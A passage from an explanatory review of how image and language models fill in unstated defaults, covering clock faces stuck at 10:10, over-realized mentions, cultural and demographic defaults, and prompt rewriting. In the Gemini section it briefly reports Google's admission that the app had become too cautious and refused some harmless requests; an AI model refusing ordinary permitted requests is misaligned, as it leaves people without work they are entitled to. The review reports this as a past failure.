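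The most recent results come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026). They wrote 801 very hard prompts with the help of AI. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, so the model has to work out a suitable number for each die. To judge a picture, a vision-language model first answers some easy questions. For most of the hard questions, it then marks the evidence, for example by drawing a box around each die, and an ordinary program does the counting and adding. Under the strict score, a picture has to pass every check.

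Nano Banana Pro led the image models with 23.9%, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%. GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, but the gains were uneven.

| Kind of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 | With rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated calculation | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Physical consistency | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Space and perspective | 18.4% | 12.5% |
| All nine kinds | 14.9% | 33.0% |

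The dice belong to the first row, where the model evidently could draw many of the answers once another model had worked them out. The pen would belong to the second, where the success rate tripled but three quarters of the pictures still failed, which fits a mixture of both causes. Rewriting did not help with perspective, probably because exact angles and positions are hard to specify in words. The quality of the rewriting model also matters, since an older one, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the total almost unchanged at 15.1%.

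Hu and colleagues also had two language models write programs that draw the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5% this way, well above any image model, though its pictures were less attractive. A program can enforce a number exactly, while ordinary denoising has no step for doing so. But even GPT-6 Astra scored only 25.6% on physical consistency, so writing code doesn't solve physical problems like the one with the pen.

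These prompts are deliberately extreme, and the scores don't measure how often current models fail on everyday requests. *RS-Gen* (2026) reports lower failure rates for picture editing. On edits that require inference about time, causes, space or logic, GPT-Image-1.5 was right 51% of the time and the newer GPT-Image-2 49%. Both scored about 95 out of 100 for visual plausibility, so wrong results usually looked convincing.

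### What expansion costs

In the expanded prompt about the pen, only the bend follows from the original. The language model added the blue ink, the wooden table and the morning light. Without them, the image model would still have had to fill in a colour and a surface, but these might have varied from picture to picture. If the program reuses one expansion for four pictures, all four will show a blue pen on a wooden table.

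Expanding a prompt can also introduce errors, because the image model receives any wrong guess as an instruction. *Dual-Process Image Generation* includes cases in which the expansion added details that conflicted with the correct picture. Such details can lead an image model to get a scene wrong that it might have drawn correctly from the short prompt.

Expanding a prompt can also make the image less faithful to what the user did say. BAGEL's thinking mode improved its inference but lowered its score for stated content from 46.4 to 39.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning can leave out things the prompt explicitly requested. Someone who lists twenty objects for a kitchen scene may get a more sensible kitchen with fewer of those objects.

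Users can't correct a rewrite of their prompt that they don't see or can't turn off. To test DALL-E 3 on short prompts, Fu and colleagues had to follow OpenAI's advice and begin each one with an instruction that included the words "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS".

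## When a default or a mention should give way

A model can miss a default, and it can also make the opposite error in two ways. It can keep a default that the request explicitly cancels, as Qwen-Image did when it drew a man for "a woman mover". It can also draw something merely because the prompt mentions it, which is called over-realization. People rarely have trouble with either, since a speaker can cancel most of what her words suggest by adding a clause. Language models make a similar mistake in text when they recommend driving to collect a lamp that anyone could carry.

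A well-known example of the first error involves requests for a glass of wine filled to the brim. OpenRouter's *Full wine glass* tests image models with this request because nearly all the wine photographs they learn from show a glass about a third full. One user in *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, says the company's later image model no longer has the problem. Clocks provide better evidence because anyone can check where the two hands are pointing.

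### Ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown the time as 10:10 for decades, and image models presumably learned this from the photographs. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. This default does no harm, since someone who doesn't mention the time probably doesn't mind what it is.

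Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models among them for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Some prompts gave the times in digits, while others described the hands ("the minute hand points exactly at the 7"), with or without a simple drawing of the three dials. Two AI models read the clocks without being given the requested times, and their readings matched on 96% of the dials.

| Request | All three right | All three at 10:10 |
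|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description plus a drawing | 75% | 2% |

When prompts gave the times in digits, two thirds of the pictures had at least one wrong clock, and describing the positions of the hands worked no better. In a pilot, the model Seedream 4 printed the requested times in the date windows of three watches and left the hands at 10:10. It had evidently processed the times as text without connecting them to the hands.

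The 10:10 default explains only some of the errors. When requests gave the time in digits, 136 of the 309 wrong dials showed 10:10. Others had the two hands swapped or showed an unrelated time. The benefit of the drawing is also hard to interpret, because some models copied its plain style as well as its angles, and a plain dial may be easier to draw.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same habit with a wider range of requested times. The most common result was still 10:10, shown on 48% of the clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Google's Nano Banana.

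### Scenes that break the rules

In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested many defaults at once, using 1,092 scenarios based on school science and social studies. Each scenario has three prompts. The first follows the real laws. The second changes a law and describes what the picture should show as a result. The third makes the same change but leaves the image model to work out the result. A vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

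| Model | Real law | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The middle column matters most because those prompts state the result. The scoring exaggerates the drop a little, since a scenario gets zero in the last two columns if the model's ordinary picture scored below 0.5. Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of objects or properties with descriptions, in case the familiar noun was prompting the familiar picture. The scores of ten open models rose, but by no more than 0.09.

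A simpler test with abstract symbols suggests that habit isn't the only problem. The test included altered rules, such as gravity pointing left. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 under the real rules and 0.52 under the altered ones, so it had trouble following both.

In *BRITE*, Tilak, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave five video models 100 deliberately implausible prompts. In one, a house cat barks at a startled mailman, and in others time runs backwards. Two annotators watched the videos and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each video matched its prompt. The average score was 73%, with Runway Gen 4.5 highest at 84% and PixVerse 5.5 lowest at 59%. Models did best at reversing social roles (79%) and worst at changing the flow of time (65%).

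The videos passed 90% of the questions about subjects but only 59% of those about actions. A video of a cat meowing would pass the question about whether there is a cat, so the overall score makes the models look better at breaking rules than they are. But we can't tell from these percentages how many videos reverted to the default. BRITE also has no ordinary versions of its prompts for comparison. Video models often get ordinary actions wrong too, as the kitchen clips showed, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with implausibility.

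Vision-language models can make a similar error by reporting the usual number of parts when a picture shows a different number. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice counting questions. GPT-5.4 was right about 48% of altered pictures and 90% of normal ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both (79% and 80%).

### A coach as fierce as a tiger

Someone who asks for a picture of a coach who is "as fierce as a tiger" doesn't expect to see a tiger in it. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, studied how image models handle such mentions. They started from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that a sentence can set up "mental spaces" besides the scene it describes, such as a memory or a comparison. Over-realization happens when something from one of those spaces appears in the scene. The researchers distinguish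 four possible outcomes for the coach request.

| Picture | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The coach has a tiger's head | Disruptive over-realization |
| The coach is human, but there is a tiger on the team's emblem and banner | Silent over-realization |
| On a poster, a tiger looms behind the coach | Correct, with the tiger as a visual metaphor |
| There is no tiger, and the coach's face and posture look fierce | Correct, with the tiger left out |

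Google's Gemini produced the second picture. Nothing in it is impossible, but the emblem shows a tiger only because the prompt contained the word. Some requesters would be happy with that. Huang and colleagues count silent cases separately, as warnings rather than errors.

The researchers wrote 698 prompts covering four situations and ran them on eight systems. Claude Opus 5 labelled the pictures, and its labels matched human labels almost as well as human labels matched each other. Every system over-realized, at rates from 41% of pictures for Ideogram v3 to 73% for Qwen-Image. Coincidence explains little of this, because when they replaced the object's word with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of any system's pictures for any of the four situations.

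The next table gives averages over the eight systems. The last column comes from a separate set of prompts that ordinary users had written.

| Situation | Example | Benchmark prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A bathroom with no horse in it | 35% | 60% |
| Thoughts | A woman at a station imagines her dead friend arriving | 74% | 51% |
| Comparison | A vest as green as a cucumber | 46% | 28% |
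| Hidden objects | Gingerbread men in a closed jar | 81% | 80% |

Counting only disruptive cases lowers the benchmark's rates for comparisons to between 7% and 28%, depending on the system. Harmless depictions, such as a tiger on a banner, are less likely in the other situations. Every system produced disruptive pictures for at least 29% of the prompts about thoughts and 54% of those about hidden objects.

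### Prompts chosen because they fail

Annotators wrote the prompts for three of the situations by hand, and kept a prompt only if Gemini had over-realized it in at least one of three pictures. The range of 41% to 73% therefore does not measure how often these systems fail in ordinary use.

The user prompts don't have this problem. Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from two public collections and found that 202 fitted one of the four situations. They then searched the rest of the collections for more examples of the two rarest situations, which brought the total to 397. They chose all of these by their wording, without looking at any pictures.

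Over-realization was less common for thoughts and comparisons in this set, so the selection had inflated those figures, but it had made almost no difference for hidden objects. A human check of 202 pictures suggested that the automatic labels slightly overcounted failures, and correcting for that would lower the four rates to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%. Even so, the selection clearly didn't cause the failure.

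These errors are uncommon in everyday use, though, because few prompts create an opportunity for them. At the uncorrected rates, about 80 of the original 10,000 prompts would go wrong in one of these ways. The true number may be higher, because the search relied on cue words such as "hidden", and some prompts go wrong without them. For example, one prompt asked for Tom behind a desk reading a letter that says "I miss you", and Gemini turned the page towards the camera, where Tom couldn't read it.

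Negation is the exception, because the systems did worse on the user prompts than on the benchmark. The benchmark's negations, which came from templates, mostly exclude things nobody would expect, such as a horse in a bathroom. Users mostly exclude something that would normally be there, such as the nose on a face or the laces on shoes. GPT-Image-1.5 over-realized 2% of the benchmark's negations and 28% of the users'. The two errors reinforce each other in the users' prompts, since both the default for shoes and the word "laces" lead the model to draw laces.

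The same thing happens with "a kitchen counter without any food". Photographs of kitchens tend to be full of things. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram, 2025) tested five older open models on 200 prompts for empty or absent things. The models got between 19% and 38% right, and between 44% and 56% after further training on about 7,600 generated pictures of empty things. The same language model filtered the training pictures and graded the results, which may have inflated the measured improvement. The training also sometimes went too far, and the models drew the container itself badly.

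### Where the tiger comes from

An image model uses a calculation called attention to determine how much each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. Huang and colleagues measured attention in three open models. For each prompt, they wrote a control that does request the object, such as "The coach is standing next to a tiger." The object's name received 83% to 90% as much attention in the original prompts as in the controls. Words such as "no", "imagines" and "like", which should keep the object out, received only 60% to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word. Pictures in which the object's name received more attention were more likely to over-realize the object.

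This fits the idea that the models treat a mention almost like a request, but doesn't prove it. The researchers measured attention without changing it, so they can't say whether the tiger would disappear if "tiger" received less. A model may also need to attend to the word. To draw a vest "as green as a cucumber", it has to get the right green from "cucumber".

The case is stronger because the text encoders mostly preserved the distinction between a comparison and a request. This is another example of a system not using knowledge it has. From the encoders' output, a simple classifier could distinguish the original prompts from the controls 81% to 100% of the time for negation, thoughts and comparisons. Qwen-Image's encoder is a language model, so it can also answer questions about a prompt. Asked whether the object in a comparison should be visible, it correctly answered "no" for 84% of the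 prompts, yet Qwen-Image over-realized 62% of its pictures for comparisons.

For hidden objects, however, the classifier did little better than chance (53% to 62%), and Qwen-Image's encoder answered correctly for only 56%. These models may not have inferred that a closed jar hides the biscuits inside it.

### Scores that favour the error

Developers often use automatic scores to compare image models. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, while PickScore and HPSv2 predict which picture people would prefer. Huang and colleagues tested these scores on pairs of pictures that the same model had made from the same prompt, one over-realized and one correct. All three rated the over-realized picture higher in about 65% of pairs.

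CLIPScore's preference is easy to explain, because a picture with a tiger in it resembles a sentence with "tiger" in it. PickScore and HPSv2 also favored the extra tiger, but that doesn't seem to show that people like it. The preference came from the disruptive pictures, and most people probably wouldn't prefer a coach with a tiger's head. When the over-realization was silent, as with the emblem, the scores showed little preference either way.

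Claude Opus 5 chose the correct picture in 88% of pairs as the judge, though it had also supplied the labels. A developer who relied on one of the other scores could easily make over-realization worse while appearing to improve the model.

### "No tiger should appear"

Huang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that explicitly excluded the object. For prompts about thoughts, this reduced how often the object appeared in GPT-Image-1.5's pictures from 89% to 14%. Not all of those appearances were errors, since a thought bubble is a good way to show what someone is imagining. The over-realization rate, which counts only the errors, fell from 61% to 4%, but the added sentence also made legitimate thought bubbles rarer.

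The extra sentence didn't keep the object out of the five open models' pictures. For thoughts, the object appeared in 85% of pictures, compared with 86% before. For comparisons, it rose from 54% to 66%, perhaps because the extra sentence names the object a second time. The two sets of comparison prompts weren't identical, so the rise is less certain than the lack of improvement.

Removing the word works much better. When a prompt-expansion program left out the object's name, 2% of the resulting pictures over-realized the object, compared with 38% when the expanded prompt named the object in order to exclude it. A user who knows this can ask for "a fierce-looking coach" without mentioning a tiger. But she has to guess which word will cause trouble, and a prompt may contain several. When asked to draw a student whose attention "drifted like a leaf in the wind" during a lecture, Gemini drew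 leaves drifting past the window and also turned the student away from the lecturer to face the camera.

### Habit or assumption?

A model can match a default without treating it as an assumption, as Cazzaniga's results for individual models show. The first column of numbers counts single clocks, and the other two count pictures with all three clocks right.

| Model | At 10:10, no time requested | Right, times in digits | Right, with a drawing |
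|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

When a prompt doesn't specify a time, Seedream 5 Pro and Flux.2 Pro behave almost identically, and both tend to draw clocks at 10:10. When the prompt gave a time in digits, Seedream 5 Pro got every clock right, while Flux.2 Pro still drew every clock at 10:10. In Seedream 5 Pro, then, 10:10 works like a default assumption that the prompt can override, but in Flux.2 Pro the wording of the prompt has no effect on it.

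A model can also fail to cancel a default for other reasons. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 by default but still got no picture right when the time was given in digits, so its main difficulty seems to be turning a time into the positions of two hands. MAI Image 2.5 can draw other times, as its results with the drawing show, but its clocks stayed at 10:10 under every wording in the study. Nine pictures per model is a small sample, although Seedream 5 Pro also got all 18 right on a second platform.

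The same reasoning applies to the family at dinner. A model that gives every diner two arms may be applying a default that people have two arms unless the prompt specifies otherwise, or it may just be repeating the usual picture. Both would give the same result on an ordinary prompt. A better test would be to ask for a father who has lost an arm and check whether he has one arm and everyone else still has two.

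## Whose defaults a model uses

Food goes to the mouth at every family dinner, but whether people use forks, chopsticks or their fingers depends on the place, the dish and the household. A model learns about both from the same pictures, and the easiest thing to learn is what most of them show. That works for where the food goes, because nearly every requester wants what most pictures show, but it works less well for how the food gets there.

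Suppose that 60% of a model's training pictures of family dinners show people eating with forks, 25% with chopsticks and 15% with their fingers. A woman in Addis Ababa, about to share a plate of injera, a flatbread that people tear and eat by hand, asks the model for a picture of a family dinner. She almost certainly wants it to show people eating with their fingers. Forks are the most common choice in the data, but they are wrong for her even if the 60% figure is accurate.

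The 60% may also be a poor guide to how the world eats, because some countries supply far more pictures than others. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three widely used training collections, and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures they could match to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy (a correlation of 0.82). These figures leave out captions that mention no place, which may have a different spread, since someone photographing their own street in Ohio has little reason to mention America.

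### Wrong, narrow or stereotyped

A default is wrong for the context when the situation calls for a different one, as when a model gives forks to the family in Addis Ababa. Narrowing occurs when many outputs would be acceptable but the model keeps producing the same one. If a hundred people ask for a family dinner and all get the same blond family of four eating pasta, there may be nothing wrong with any single picture, and people will notice the problem only if they compare them. A stereotype ties a default to a social group, so that the model adds a fixed set of traits whenever a request names the group. For example, a model might draw a hundred quite different Mexican families and put a sombrero on every father.

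One output can have all three faults, but fixing one may leave the others. More variety in faces and rooms won't remove the sombreros, and a model that always draws the right cutlery for the city may still draw the same family every time.

### From a tendency to a near-certainty

Preference training can cause narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the people whose ratings the training uses, because people tend to like what is familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was according to a base model, which has had no preference training. The more probable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The researchers describe the rating of an output *y* as

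$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

leaving out noise. Here *r*_true is how good the output really is, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is how strongly raters favour the typical. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Preference training looks for outputs with high ratings, but with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between the two is

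$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If all the outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probability raised to a power greater than 1, which makes the most likely output even more likely. The table shows this effect for the dinner, with α at 0.57.

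| | Power | Forks | Chopsticks | Fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.57) | 2 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 6.7 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

With the weak penalty, the share of pictures with chopsticks falls from 25% to about 0.3%, even though those pictures are just as good.

This calculation is idealized. Real training may stop well short of the best trade-off, and the estimates of α come from ratings of text, not pictures. But something similar does happen to image models. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that after several existing kinds of preference training, varied prompts produce much the same faces, styles, layouts and colour tones. The paper's own training method kept more variety and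 also scored better on preference, so pleasing people does not require this much narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite problem in some language models on some datasets, where answers are more varied than they should be.

### People, homes and food

Early studies of image models focused on how the models depicted people. Balestri (2026) describes two from 2023 in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts mentioning only an occupation or a trait produced pictures that exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities.

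Balestri repeated the simplest of these tests on newer products, asking Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. Software classified more than 96% of the people in the 3,200 pictures as white, which is probably not a sensible guess for any population of users. Gemini mostly drew women and GPT mostly drew men, so a bias shared by all web pictures doesn't fully explain the defaults.

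Labels for social groups can shift the default considerably. *GLEaN* (2026) used over 1,000 generated pictures for each of 40 labels. According to its classifier, 57% of the pictures of "an activist" showed men, compared with 96% for "a homeless person". Homeless people in many countries are mostly men, but a model that shows men 96% of the time exaggerates that majority.

Requests for pictures of homes, food and objects often leave out the country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open image models on 36 kinds of subject, including houses, main dishes, clothing and weddings. The prompts named the United States, China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or no country. The pictures with no country named were most like the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1, compared with 0.888 for China and Korea. Houses and landmarks tended to look traditional for most of the countries,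 but often looked modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. The United States was the only Western country tested, so the study can't distinguish an American default from a broadly Western one.

Naming the country doesn't necessarily help, partly because of prompt expansion. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, which all rewrite prompts before generating an image. They also sent each prompt with a place added, translated into a language of that place. The rewritten prompts that named no place were closest to those for the United States. For Switzerland and Finland, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of ten typical words, whatever the subject. Prompts for Finland got snow and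 birches even when they were about politics or advertising. Prompts for Switzerland got chalets and fondue, and those for Mexico got sombreros and cactuses.

Translation may account for some of the distance between places, since the American prompts, like those with no place, were in English. It can't account for all of it, because Germany came third closest. To check whether the rewriting affects the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only after rewriting. For India, the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, so that stereotype came partly from the image models themselves. The main comparison covered only four countries, all with English prompts. Still, it suggests that someone in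 Helsinki who asks for a picture of a living room may get a vaguely American one if she doesn't mention Finland and a stereotypically snowy one if she does.

People may not notice a model's mistakes even in pictures of their own country. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people rated pictures of their own cultures, and some of the supposedly Swiss ones showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German in the group gave those pictures lower ratings, while the French-speaking Swiss did not notice the error.

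### When the model doesn't know the word

Someone who types "hevonen", the Finnish word for "horse", wants a picture of a horse. The image model Midjourney may not recognize the word, but it always produces a picture. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) tried 130 short prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to know, including invented names, garbled words, web addresses and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. They identified ten "default images", near-identical pictures that recurred across unrelated prompts. One shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Someone who types "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, might get a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face instead of a picture of the dish.

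All these pictures started from the same random noise, which makes them more alike. With varied noise, the pictures shared some motifs but were less obviously versions of one image. The researchers therefore also collected 757,728 pictures that ordinary users had generated, mostly with varying noise, from prompts of at most 25 characters. They searched these for groups of similar pictures whose prompts had little in common, and found 4,715 groups containing just under 5% of the pictures. This percentage doesn't estimate how often default images occur on Midjourney overall, because the sample excludes longer prompts, in which the words the model recognizes usually determine the picture.

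People disliked default images when the mismatch with the prompt was obvious. In a small survey of 48 people, a default image scored 2.4 out of 7 for satisfaction, and an image that matched its prompt scored 4.6. But the researchers also took a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, replaced "raven" with a nonsense word, and showed people the resulting image alongside the original prompt. The image looked almost as if it could contain a raven, and it scored 4.9. The exact scores mean little because each condition had only one image, but people can evidently be satisfied with an image without realizing that the model ignored a word in their prompt.

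### Answers for no particular country

Language models have to choose a country whenever someone asks for the emergency number or the legal drinking age without saying where. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages. In the languages other than English, 50% of the responses contained the American answer, though it would have been right by coincidence only 26% of the time, because other countries sometimes have the same rule.

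Most responses that included an American answer also gave the correct local one. In 17.5% of responses, the model answered correctly for the local context and added the American answer unnecessarily. For example, it answered a question in Korean about the international dialling code with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution.

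Training models to follow instructions made them list more possible answers. This gave smaller countries a better chance of being mentioned, but the models added the United States disproportionately often.

The language of a question can also determine which country a model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven chatbots 60 short prompts about taxes, labour law, healthcare and similar subjects, in English and in Chinese, and noted which country's rules each answer described.

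| Chatbots and language | Rules described | No instruction | Told to give one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, in English | American | 29% | 70% |
| American, in Chinese | Chinese | 43% | 59% |
| Chinese, in English | American | 16% | 81% |
| Chinese, in Chinese | Chinese | 62% | 46% |

Without instructions, most answers to the English prompts compared countries or stayed general. When pressed to give a single answer, even chatbots from China defaulted to the American one. The prompts were bare phrases such as "legal protections against discrimination", so people who ask fuller questions may reveal more about where they live.

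Customs show the same pattern as laws. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, which an Indonesian host would normally put aside to open later. When no country was named, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity just before it answered, with and without a country named. Naming the United States changed this activity least, as if the model had already assumed that country.

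The default extends to spelling and vocabulary. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models asked for English write American English, and that asking for British English reduces American usage but doesn't always eliminate it.

### Which default is right?

Always drawing the most likely case gives the fewest wrong pictures when each person gets only one. If 60% of requesters want forks, 25% want chopsticks and 15% want fingers, as above, always drawing forks satisfies 60% of them. Drawing each in proportion satisfies only 44.5% (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²), because many people who wanted forks get something else. A fixed default is also predictable, and anyone who dislikes it can add a few words to the request. But the same 40% have to add them every time. If the proportions come from the training pictures and not from the people using the model, those who have to add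 words may even be the majority.

This argument supports some of the behaviour that Mor-Lan and colleagues count as bias. They expect a model answering in Spanish to represent each Spanish-speaking country equally, so they penalise it for favouring Mexico over Honduras. But Mexico has more than ten times as many people, and a human who knew nothing else about the questioner would also guess Mexico. The argument doesn't justify giving an American answer to a question in Korean.

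A language model can also assume the most likely case and say so. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, marks down an answer that assumes American law or institutions when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer prominently says that it applies there. Wang and Suresh likewise want any answer based on one country's rules to begin by naming the country. For legal questions this seems clearly right, since it adds only a sentence and lets the reader notice if the model has assumed the wrong country.

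A model can show several outputs instead of guessing which one the requester wants. Hutchinson and colleagues propose this for pictures, where a requester can compare four in a few seconds and may prefer one she hadn't thought of. The system has to vary the pictures deliberately, because four random draws from the original proportions would include a picture with fingers only 48% of the time, and after strong preference training they would almost never include one.

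For text, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for five answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. When they asked for American states this way, the probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, whereas asking directly kept producing California and Texas. The method is a good remedy for narrowing, but at best it reproduces the proportions of the training collection, so it can't correct a collection in which African homes are rare.

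Adapting to the user addresses the cause of the problem, which is that the model lacks a fact the requester knows. If the model had the information that she lived in Addis Ababa and was planning dinner, it would not need to give her an average result or make her look through pictures of forks. In support of this, Arif and colleagues found that a single sentence naming the country removed most of the gap.

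But the clues to a requester's country are often poor. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance needs German rules, but a model that goes by her language will give her Chinese ones. The requester's country may also be irrelevant, as when someone in Helsinki wants a picture of Mexico. And models can adapt too readily to false information. When Arif and colleagues named the country but also stated a false custom, such as Indonesian hosts opening presents at once, the share of answers that fitted the real custom fell from 58–75% to 16–43%. A mistake in a user profile could have a similar effect.

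The argument for correcting a model's defaults towards a wider range is strongest when they concern people. No single picture of a white person is a mistake, so an individual user can't identify the fault or fix it by rewording a prompt. Only the developer sees millions of outputs and can change the overall pattern. There is also no special reason to defer to the mix of people in the training data, since it mostly reflects who had cameras and wrote captions in English.

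The developer still has to decide how wide a range of families the model should produce. If the range matched the world's population, more than one in six families would be Indian when the request doesn't specify a nationality. Matching the product's users would give a different mixture, and treating every country equally would make families from Tuvalu as common as families from India. The developer can measure how far a model is from any of these targets, but those measurements don't determine which target is fair.

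### Gemini's soldiers

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini app for a German soldier in 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. The app also drew America's Founding Fathers as people of various ethnicities. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

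Raghavan defended the original aim by saying that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. That is reasonable, because those requests leave ethnicity open. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the army and the date almost settle it, and a requester would take that for granted. Google had replaced one default with another, "show a range", which also needed to be cancelled when the situation ruled it out.

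The episode is therefore a good argument against correcting every request, but a weak one against correcting at all. A fair test would use pairs of prompts, as in the questions about carrying a couch or a lamp. A model should vary the people it draws when asked for "a person" but not when asked for the soldier. In 2024 Gemini varied them even for the soldier. In Balestri's test two years later, a newer Google model varied them too little, and nearly everyone it drew was white.

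## Guessing, spelling out, asking or checking

The Gemini app drew its German soldiers without asking any questions. Instead of guessing what a request leaves out, many models can now ask the user or check the files, settings and messages they have access to. The user can also spell out the requirement beforehand.

### Guessing

Letting the model guess takes no effort from the requester and often works. Yang and colleagues tested three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) on three tasks with 20 requirements each. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, and every requirement was stated in some prompts and omitted from others. The models met 41.1% of omitted requirements almost without fail and many of the others less reliably. On average, omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6%, but the largest drop was 93.1%.

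Developers seem to be poor judges of what a prompt needs to specify. Some of the 60 requirements came from developers' published prompts, and the models met 65.2% of those even when the prompt omitted them.

Relying on a guess is risky because it can stop working without warning. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt stated, results varied more than twice as much for an omitted requirement as for a stated one. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates changed little or helped, but results got worse by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Developers can easily miss these drops because they are unlikely to test for a requirement that nobody wrote down.

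Small error rates also add up. If an output depends on ten defaults and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

To get all ten right in 90% of outputs, the model would have to meet each one about 99% of the time. If it met each one 98% of the time, the level Yang and colleagues used, all ten would hold in only 82% of outputs. Real errors probably cluster, since a difficult request may break several defaults at once. Clustering would leave more outputs with no errors, but never more than 90% in the first example.

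### Spelling out

Spelling out every requirement leaves less for the model to guess, but models meet each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many. In Yang and colleagues' test, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. When the prompt stated 19, the average rate per requirement fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If the errors were independent, at most about 5% of GPT-4o's outputs would meet all 19.

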